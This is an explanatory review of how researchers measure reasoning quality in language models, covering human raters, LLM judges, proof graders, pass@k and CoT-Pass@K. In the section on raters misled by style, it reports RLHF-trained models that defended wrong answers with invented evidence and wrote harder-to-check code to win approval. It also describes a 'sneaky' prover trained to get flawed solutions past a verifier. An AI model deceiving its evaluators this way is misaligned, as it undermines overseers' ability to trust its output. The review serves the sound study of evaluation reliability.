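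The ratings still have some value after a failed test, particularly if the rubric made raters point to a specific faulty step, but the researchers can't treat a general preference as blind. They could rewrite all the traces in one style before raters see them, although this may repair or introduce errors.

### Questions that the text cannot answer

A rubric can also ask for something that no reader could know. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe ether0, a chemistry model that they trained with a mixture of SFT and reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems. Five experts, four with doctorates and one doctoral candidate, each rated 15 of its traces. They recorded on a five-point scale how far they agreed with three statements:

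- "Genuineness" meant that the trace "does not contain any contrived or performative reasoning".
- "Faithful" meant that the model reached its answer "based on the reasoning trace only", without sudden leaps of judgment.
- "Exploration" meant that the trace contained non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking.

A chemist reading a trace can see a sudden leap in the text, but can't tell whether the model used the trace to reach its answer. Adding experts wouldn't help, because they would all read the same words. They can't judge "genuineness" from the text either, because a check is performative if it doesn't affect what the model does next. Experts can see exploration, but rating it has the same weakness as counting reflective phrases.

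Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the ratings that ether0's reasoning is generally coherent and proceeds logically to the answer, which is roughly what experts can judge by reading. The experts saw only the finished model, so their ratings don't show whether training improved the reasoning. Other evidence in the paper suggests that some of the training made it worse. As accuracy rose during reinforcement learning, traces began to contain invented chemicals, stray foreign characters and ungrounded passages, and an LLM judge gave fewer of them its top grade. Having experts compare traces from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which, would have been more informative.

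Medicine has rubrics that researchers validated on doctors before applying them to language models. The Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, awards up to 10 points for how well a written assessment summarises a case and explains the leading and alternative diagnoses. Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues (2024) used it in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*. GPT-4 scored higher than both senior physicians and residents (doctors in specialist training), but its answers contained incorrect reasoning more often than the residents' did. Validation on doctors may not carry over to models, because a doctor needs knowledge and effort to write a complete assessment, whereas a language model writes at length by default. This study, too, tested a finished model rather than the effect of training.

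### Two recent blinded comparisons

*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) reports a blinded evaluation of 580 pairs of traces from one model, Qwen3-8B. One prompt told the model to work through phases of planning, monitoring and evaluation, taken from the psychologist Ann Brown's theory of how people regulate their thinking. The other prompts were simpler, such as a request to reason step by step. The raters were volunteers from the researchers' institute who held a degree or were studying for one. Each rated 10 samples, with the two traces in random order. Excluding ties, they judged the traces from the phased prompt more trustworthy in 84.1% of comparisons and more self-aware in 84.2%.

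These preferences are much larger than the differences in accuracy. The phased traces won 82.0% of the trustworthiness comparisons against the step-by-step prompt, yet the two prompts' accuracy was 91.65% and 90.89% on GSM8K and 82.56% and 82.15% on CorrectBench, the benchmarks that supplied the pairs. Hiding the prompt's name can't have concealed much, because the raters commented on the separation into phases. The self-awareness question was also about how explicitly the model monitored itself, which the phased prompt had instructed it to do.

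The same study also has a result that depends less on raters' impressions. When a trace contained an initial error, raters recorded whether the model later improved its answer. It did after 12 of 24 errors with the phased prompt and 7 of 43 with the others. A change of layout alone is less likely to produce this difference, because the measure depends on what happened to the answer. But the numbers are small, and the errors occurred in different traces, so those made under the phased prompt may have been easier to fix.

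*Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a double-blind pilot in which experts in the relevant sciences compared traces from SciReasoner, a model for proteins, molecules and crystals, with traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model. The experts preferred SciReasoner in 94% of 177 judgments and called another 4% ties. Its average score was 8.7 out of 10, against 4.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The five scales included coherence, plausibility and grounding in evidence, which an expert can assess to some degree by reading.

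However, the two models differ in much more than one stage of training. SciReasoner started from a different base model and has its own vocabulary for molecular structure. It also gives better answers. On predicting protein function, one of the three pilot tasks, it scored 0.59 on the benchmark and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.35. Experts who recognised the better answer may have rated the reasoning higher because of it. They may also have recognised the model, because SciReasoner's traces contain coded fragments of protein structure, such as "DDLPPVDDP", that a general-purpose model is unlikely to write.

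Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.5, not human experts, to compare SciReasoner before and after reinforcement learning. SciReasoner's overall score on one set of protein traces rose from 7.77 to 8.33. Since the experts didn't make this comparison, their preference, however large, isn't evidence of the training's effect.

| Study | Raters | Material | What the raters compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 olympiad-level judges | 5,062 proofs | Six finished models |
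| Narayanan and colleagues | Five chemistry experts | 15 traces each | Nothing (one finished model) |
| Elenjical and colleagues | Volunteers with or studying for a degree | 580 pairs | Prompts for one model |
| Tang and colleagues | Experts in the relevant sciences | 177 judgments | Two different finished models |

### Raters misled by style

Two older studies checked raters' approval against independent measures of correctness. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used SFT to train smaller models on up to about 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They rated about 70% of the smaller models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

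On benchmarks of knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models trained on this broad mixture were no more accurate than their starting models, and sometimes less. They had learned ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone, opening overviews and closing summaries. One answer printed in the paper, about a reinforcement learning method, has the same structure as ChatGPT's but is wrong throughout. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that raters without expertise or much time missed such errors.

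SFT changed more than style in this study. The starting models often failed to follow instructions at all, while the trained ones stayed on task. Imitation also improved accuracy when the researchers trained on 6,000 examples of the kind of factual question that the test contained. But the study does show that blinded raters, at least if they are not experts, can rate a model almost as highly as a much stronger one when training has not improved its accuracy.

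Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closer to the comparison needed to support a claim about training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve, usually as predicted by a second model trained on human ratings. The researchers collected output from before and after this training on 250 questions about long stories and 250 programming problems. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the story answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. None of them knew which version had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

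After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 points on the stories, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, raters' approval of its answers about the stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. Approval of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. With the first reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers to the story questions. Each question had only two options, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%.

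Raters' comments suggested how this happened. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with consistent but false arguments. Its programs became less readable and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. Such flaws are harder to spot than the obvious one in Trace C. Even in a blinded rating, a reader with three minutes can't check a quotation against a story of about 5,000 tokens.

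Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They found that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text in one of the two story settings, accuracy rose along with the reward.

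Their corrected run also used a newer model and asked it to reason step by step. When they kept those changes but truncated the stories again, accuracy was much lower than with the full text, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated human supervisors who have no time to read it.

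The critique seriously weakens the study as evidence about RLHF in general. It matters less to what the study shows about the reliability of raters, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human ratings and their objection is to how the misleading answers were produced. Raters who didn't know the source of the answers still approved more of the trained model's wrong answers than those of its starting version.

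Training can also make errors easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school math problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. They rewarded a "helpful" version for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" version for incorrect solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people checking the solutions under a time limit judged the helpful version's solutions more accurately and the sneaky version's less accurately.

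Raters' error rate therefore depends partly on the text they are reading, and an estimate made on one model's output may not hold for another's. A study of training can measure the rate separately for each model by having experts regrade, without a time limit, a random sample of the traces the raters approved. If the experts find more missed errors in the trained model's traces, part of the apparent improvement comes from errors that have become harder to see.

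## Automated judges of reasoning

Expert grading is slow and expensive. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour et al., 2026) reports that 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 mathematical proofs. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade 13,500 reasoning traces for about $12. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge when they want to show that a model reasons better. A judge reads the same text as a human rater, so its scores can't show causal use either. They can be evidence of validity only if the judge can tell sound traces from flawed ones, and can do so equally well before and after training.

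### How a judge produces a score

The Filtered Reasoning Score, or FRS, has the usual ingredients. The judge receives the question, the model's full response, the right answer and a rubric. It then gives the trace a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on each of four dimensions:

- "Faithfulness" means that the reasoning is internally consistent and takes no hidden shortcuts.
- "Coherence" means that each step leads smoothly to the next.
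- "Utility" means that every step helps to solve the problem and the calculations are right.
- "Factuality" means that the steps are accurate and grounded in the problem.

The first of these is not faithfulness in the usual sense, which no judge can assess from the text alone.

Each score s becomes (s − 1)/4, and the trace's overall score is the average of the four results, usually shown out of 100. A trace with four 5s gets 100, and one with 2, 1, 1 and 5 gets 31.

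Pathak and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem from each of nine models on six benchmarks. They estimated the model's confidence in each trace from the probabilities of its least likely tokens, and kept the 10% with the highest confidence. FRS is the average score the judge gives to a random sample of these traces. The filter is useful in practice because deployed systems often output whichever answer the model is most confident in.

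Because of the filter, training can raise a model's FRS without improving its traces on average. Suppose half of a model's traces score 90 and the other half score 50. If the model's confidence is unrelated to quality, its FRS is 70. If training makes the model more confident in its better traces, FRS can rise to 90 through better selection alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the study scored 79.9 with the filter and 63.1 without it, so a study of training should report both scores.

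Giving the judge the right answer helps it recognise wrong ones, but it also lets accuracy influence the score. Pathak and colleagues highlight two models that each solved 63.6% of the MATH-500 problems but differed by 16.5 points on FRS. They measured accuracy on one answer per problem, generated without random sampling, but calculated FRS from the most confident of the random samples. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the two models' most confident samples were right 77.1% and 49.8% of the time, so accuracy may explain part of the FRS gap.

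A better comparison is between the first of those models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Phi-4-Reasoning, whose most confident traces were right 79.3% of the time. Their FRS values were 88.5 and 69.7. Pathak and colleagues trace this gap to a habit of Phi-4-Reasoning's, which was to solve the problem briefly and then repeat itself at length. In one example, the model divided 249 pages by 3 days, got 83, and then wrote variations on "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave this trace the scores of 2, 1, 1 and 5 in the example above. But the division is valid, and the repetition doesn't make it less so. (In another example, the model skipped the derivation altogether, which is a real fault in the reasoning.)

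Another automatic grader, a process reward model that scores each step separately, ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first of the nine models on the mathematics benchmarks, whereas FRS ranked it eighth. Each repeated sentence was acceptable as a step, so the process reward model did not penalize the repetition. Researchers who want to measure validity have to decide in advance whether such repetition should lower a model's score.

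### Several qualities or one general impression?

The FRS scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by all four scores, with a correlation of 0.994.

One explanation is that the judge forms a general impression of a trace and bases three of its scores on it. Psychologists call this a halo effect when human raters do it. The format makes this easy because the judge gives all four scores in one reply. The rubric's definitions also overlap, since an unjustified leap lowers faithfulness and missing connecting logic lowers coherence.

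The correlations may instead be high because the three qualities really do go together. They compare averages for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, and a weak model is likely to be worse than a strong one on all three. Correlations between averages can be high even if the scores often diverge on individual traces. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by planting a single flaw in a sound trace, such as a wrong multiplication, and checking which scores fall. If the score for smooth transitions falls as much as the score for correct calculation, the scores reflect a general impression of the trace.

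Whichever explanation is right, reported gains in faithfulness, coherence and utility are closer to one finding than to three. That one finding also gets three quarters of the weight in the average.

### Rubrics that reward style

A judge can also follow its rubric perfectly and still measure style. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) compared two sets of 20 human-made reasoning traces about fiction, intended as training data. One set came from conversations between an expert and an interviewer, and the same expert wrote the other alone. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the traces on five dimensions, with the source of each trace hidden.

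One dimension was the "naturalness" of the reasoning process, scored from 1 for flat, polished conclusions with no trace of trial and error to 5 for "a live, breathing reasoning flow" with hesitation and self-correction. The conversations averaged 4.80 and the solo texts 1.30. On the completeness of the reasoning chain, which is closer to validity, the averages were 2.91 and 2.63, a difference that could easily be chance. The solo texts scored higher on information density, 4.07 to 3.02. The judges scored each dimension in a separate request, and these results show that they can distinguish qualities when the rubric clearly separates them.

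Zou and Xu want training data that preserves an expert's false starts, so naturalness is a reasonable goal for them. But naturalness would fail as a measure of improved reasoning for the same reason that a count of reflective phrases would.

The FRS rubric can penalize hesitation. In one of its examples, a model had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first got 4 for the factor, expressed doubt, got 12 by another method, wrote that it was confused, checked again and correctly answered 23. The judge gave it 2 on every dimension, partly for the contradiction and the repeated checks. A rubric for naturalness would probably have rewarded the same hesitation, so studies using the two rubrics could reach opposite conclusions about training that made a model hesitate more.

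Narrower questions leave less room for such preferences. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to check whether small changes to test questions, such as typos, had altered the right answer or removed necessary information. Three experts also labelled samples of the changes most likely to cause damage. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. A judge that approved every change would have produced nearly the same figure, 100%, so even a simple question needs human labels, which are most informative on cases where something did go wrong.

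### Polished proofs with serious errors

Proofs provide a harder test, since experts can establish whether a judge's verdict is right. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems and that experts scored from 0 to 7. When o3 judged the proofs with only the problem and general instructions, its scores averaged 0.92 points above the experts'. When it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem, this bias almost disappeared, and the average error fell from 1.68 points to 0.96.

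Removing the reference material raised o3's grades by 1.7 points on weak proofs (scores of 0 to 2) and lowered them by 0.8 points on strong ones (scores of 5 to 7). In one case, o3 with the material flagged a crucial inequality that fails and gave the proof 1 point. Without the material, it labeled the same proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs on which these two versions of the judge disagreed most. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. This suggests that polish can mislead judges that lack a reference solution. The evidence would be stronger if the paper also reported how many of the other flawed proofs were polished, since models write most of their proofs in a confident, professional style.

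Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven automated judges on university-level proofs, counting a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. For comparison, the agreement between experts in the Open Proof Corpus was consistent with experts missing only about one flaw in eleven. These judges date from 2025, and newer models may catch more errors.

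The overall pass rate can hide such mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest figure to the experts' 67.7%. But it failed 12.3% of the sound proofs and passed 39.6% of the flawed ones, and these errors partly cancelled:

0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722.

If only 30% of the proofs had been sound, a judge with the same error rates would have passed 54% of them.

Formatting had a smaller influence. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, tended to favour proofs with a higher density of LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. The correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

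### What a long trace does to a verdict

Another way to test a judge is to keep the answer fixed and vary what accompanies it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) asked judges whether answers to factual questions were right, first without the reasoning trace and then with it. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, which was right only 23.2% of the time. The table converts the paper's results into shares of the wrong and right answers.

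| Judge | Wrong answers passed, without trace | Wrong answers passed, with trace | Right answers rejected, without trace | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Reading the trace made the weak judge much more lenient. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 catch wrong answers, but also led it to reject almost half of the right ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge became more lenient after reading the trace. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces seem plausible and well structured even when they lead to wrong answers.

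They also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, at the beginning of Qwen3-8B's traces. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. The pass rate fell only to 39.2% when the same kind of statement was at the end of the trace.

These judges assessed answers, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well they grade reasoning. Tu and colleagues also had the judges give verdicts without reasoning first, which probably made them less careful. Still, the experiment shows that a trace's fluency can change a judge's verdict on an answer, even though the trace's wording can't affect whether that answer is correct.

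### Judges are less accurate on unfamiliar writing

A judge that works well on one kind of text may not work on another. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four judges grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers to the same problems by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts' score exactly on 67.6% of the models' answers but only 37.7% of the students'. It was wrong by two points or more on 12.8% of the models' answers and 28.7% of the students'. The students' answers were not inherently ambiguous, because a second human grader matched the first on 82% of a sample of 50 and never differed by two points. All four judges did worse on student work, though the gap was small for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was poor on both.

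Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 hard cases in a standard style, but this did not fix the judge, so unfamiliar wording does not seem to be the whole problem. They suggest that students make more varied mistakes than models do and take steps that a model would not predict. Training can also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes, along with its wording, so rewriting all traces in one style may not make a judge equally accurate before and after training.

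### Where judges agree with experts

The best judges are nevertheless impressive. Ma and colleagues' ProofGrader takes the median of five scores from o3, which receives the reference solution and marking scheme each time. Its score was within one point of the experts' score on 77.7% of the proofs, while two experts grading the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader was also not generally lenient, as it scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

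ProofGrader was also useful for choosing among proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 recent problems and used several judges to pick the best. Experts gave ProofGrader's picks an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for perfect picks and 2.48 for those of a judge that gave only verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". Part of this success depends on shared criteria, because ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the experts. When a single run of o3 graded with newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20.

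Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader, from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), gave different models average scores that correlated with experts' scores at 0.96 on a basic set of proof problems and 0.93 on an advanced set.

Some evidence also favours less specialised judges. Ten people rated 500 of the traces in the FRS study, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GPT-4o-mini's. The human and model scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time, though random scores on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. Scores from Claude Haiku 4.5, a judge from another company, had a correlation of 0.825 with GPT-4o-mini's on individual traces. Pathak and colleagues also used FRS to predict whether a model's most confident trace would be better than a random one. The prediction still worked, though less well, after they adjusted for length, variety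 of vocabulary and repeated phrases, so these features don't fully explain the score.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

A correlation across models shows that a judge can distinguish strong models from weak ones, which usually differ by a lot. Suppose five models write sound proofs 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and the judge's estimates are alternately 8 points too high and 8 points too low, giving 18%, 22%, 58%, 62% and 98%. The correlation with the true figures is still 0.96. But the estimated gap is 36 points between the second and third models and 4 points between the third and fourth, when both gaps are really 20 points.

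A study of training compares two versions of one model, whose scores may differ by only a few points. The comparison is fair if the judge makes the same errors on both versions, but a correlation across models doesn't test this. Errors can depend strongly on which model wrote the text. In Ma and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points and underrated o3's by 0.09, even with the reference material. However, Gonzalez and colleagues found that their judges had almost no bias towards their own proofs after adjusting for proof quality.

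Polish can make an LLM judge report a false gain, as it can with human raters. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound both before and after training, and training only makes the flawed ones more polished. The judge passes 90% of the sound traces both times, but the share of flawed traces it passes rises from 30% to 45%.

| | Sound traces passed | Flawed traces passed | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
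| Before training | 90% | 30% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |
| After training | 90% | 45% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 45% = 67.5% |

The pass rate rises by 7.5 points with no change in reasoning. With 1,000 traces from each version, the rise would be too large to attribute to chance. Any measure that relies on a judge's verdicts has the same weakness, including CoT-Pass@K, which counts a right answer only if the judge also accepts the steps.

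A judge can also hide a real improvement. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader tended to penalise false starts even when the model went on to write a correct proof. Suppose training raises the share of sound traces from 50% to 60% but also adds false starts, so that the judge now passes only 80% of the sound traces and still passes 30% of the flawed ones. The pass rate is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as before.

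Researchers can correct for these errors if experts grade a random sample of traces from each version. Let p be the judge's overall pass rate, t the share of sound traces that it passes and f the share of flawed traces that it passes. The true share of sound traces is then

(p − f) / (t − f).

In the example with polished errors, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50% before training and (0.675 − 0.45)/(0.90 − 0.45) = 50% afterwards. But if the researchers validate the judge only on the starting model and reuse those error rates for the trained model, they get (0.675 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 62.5% after training. The correction then increases the false gain from 7.5 points to 12.5.

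The expert sample also has to be fairly large. If it contains 100 flawed traces from the trained model, the estimate of f has a margin of error of about 10 points, which alone makes the corrected share uncertain by about 11 points. With 400, that uncertainty falls to about 5 points.

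## Counting only right answers reached by correct steps

Automated judges make errors, but they let researchers use a stricter score that counts an attempt as a success only if its final answer is right and a judge accepts the steps. This measure came out of a dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at selecting among solutions it could already produce.

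### With enough attempts, the starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. Drawing exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. They therefore drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and calculated for each problem

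pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the proportion of possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B on six benchmarks, with up to k = 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Programming and visual problems gave similar curves.

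A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the starting model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

The next table follows one GRPO run on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. All values are percentages.

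| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The decline at 256 attempts is much smaller than the gain at one attempt, and it is not universal. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH-500 all six left pass@256 slightly above the starting model's 96.2%. (With GRPO, further training then brought it down to 95.4%.)

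On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more probable without adding new ones. By contrast, SFT on a stronger model's traces raised the whole pass@k curve in their tests.

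GRPO's formula may explain this. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's mean, so all the advantages are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about standard RLVR, which has no successful trace to reinforce on problems slightly too hard for the model. But the paper argues that a curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve, so the limit may come from the usual training recipe and not from reinforcement learning in general. The Decoder reported a related objection from the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued that training only on MATH and GSM8K cannot show the fundamental limits of reinforcement learning.

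### Lucky answers

Pass@k is very permissive when the answers are short numbers. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a set of 30 problems, it would get credit for about 19. Models don't guess at random, and one that keeps making the same mistake gains nothing from extra attempts. Still, a single success in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence that a model can solve a problem.

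*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes requiring reliability instead. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. If a model gets a problem right in 1% of attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, but the problem doesn't count towards Cover@0.1. This removes most lucky guesses without a judge. It also removes the sound solutions that a model rarely finds, which Yue and colleagues were looking for.

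Yue and colleagues took three precautions against lucky answers. They included programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also removed the AIME problems that the starting model could occasionally answer without a reasoning trace, and found similar curves on the remaining 18. Finally, they read the traces behind right answers on the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one correct trace for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

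These checks answer much of the objection, but the AIME numbers are tiny and the readers could make mistakes. One of the two AIME traces that the paper prints as correct uses a sound formula but isn't valid, because it contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model has to add 195, 367, 562 and 900, which gives 2,024, and subtract 437 and 2 × 234, which total 905. It wrote 1,924 and 805 instead. Both numbers are 100 too small, so the difference is still 1,119 and the final answer of 73 is right.

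### CoT-Pass@K

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that lucky answers explain why starting models appear to catch up. (A different Wen and colleagues studied misled raters.) Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the pass@k formula but replaces c, the number of attempts with right answers, with d, the number that also have correct traces. If 2 of 10 attempts are right and only one of those has a correct trace, pass@5 is 78% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%. They also report d/c, the share of right answers that have correct traces.

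The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model that another group had trained from it with RLVR, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, AMC23 and Minerva. The judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, read each trace three times. The researchers applied three voting rules, which counted a trace as correct if any, most or all of the three verdicts were favourable. Suppose the judge approves a certain flawed trace 30% of the time, independently on each reading. The trace then passes 66% of the time under the first rule, 22% under the second and 3% under the third. But if the judge always overlooks the flaw, the trace always passes under all three rules, so the voting rules only address inconsistent verdicts.

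The starting model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both AIME sets for every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more persuasive because its problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, since the starting model soon found acceptable solutions to most problems. RLVR did not improve results on Minerva, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's physics content and free-form answers.

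The paper prints several solutions in which the starting model reached the right answer by faulty steps. In one, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed the figure's centre on the curve, although the problem puts it at the origin. Its answer, 480, was still correct.

A positive result on this measure rules out lucky answers only if the judge recognises them. A large K also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because one wrongly approved trace is enough to count a problem as solved. If a model reaches the right answer by flawed steps in 2% of attempts, and the judge approves a tenth of those, the model has an 87% chance of at least one false success in 1,024 attempts. This kind of error would mostly help the starting model, so it can't explain the trained model's lead.

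Part of that lead could come from the model writing out its work more fully after training. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. If the model starts writing down a step that it previously worked out but omitted, CoT-Pass@K can rise even though the model solves the problem the same way.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge that Wen and colleagues had used. They took 720 solutions with right answers from newer models and changed one number in the middle of each trace. The judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. Two larger judges were no better at detecting the change. They rejected many more solutions only when the final answer was wrong, and the increase was smaller if the trace consistently supported the wrong answer. So their verdicts depended mainly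 on whether the trace and the answer agreed.

This seriously weakens CoT-Pass@K as a check on subtle errors. It doesn't overturn the original comparison, because mistaking a rhombus for a square is a much larger error than altering one number when the later steps still use its true value. In the same audit, requiring the judge's approval lowered the scores of older models, including Qwen2.5-32B, by an average of 19.7 points, so judges do reject many of those models' right answers. The average drop for newer models was only 4.1 points. Newer models may write sounder solutions, or their errors may be harder to detect, and the measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

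### Why rewarding answers might favour sound traces

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain how a reward that ignores the trace could improve it. Suppose that a share p of the model's traces on a problem is sound. Sound traces lead to the right answer with probability α and flawed ones with probability β. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so in a large group the mean reward is

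μ = pα + (1 − p)β,

and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). By GRPO's formula, the average advantages are

- for sound traces, (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- for flawed traces, (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. On average, the training then makes sound traces more probable and flawed traces less probable.

For example, suppose a fraction p = 0.2 of traces are sound, and that sound traces reach the right answer with probability α = 0.9 and flawed ones with probability β = 0.3. The mean reward is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, and the standard deviation is √(0.42 × 0.58) = 0.494. Sound traces receive an average advantage of 0.48/0.494 = +0.97, and flawed ones receive −0.12/0.494 = −0.24. This works even if the model reasons poorly at the start, as long as sound traces succeed more often than flawed ones.

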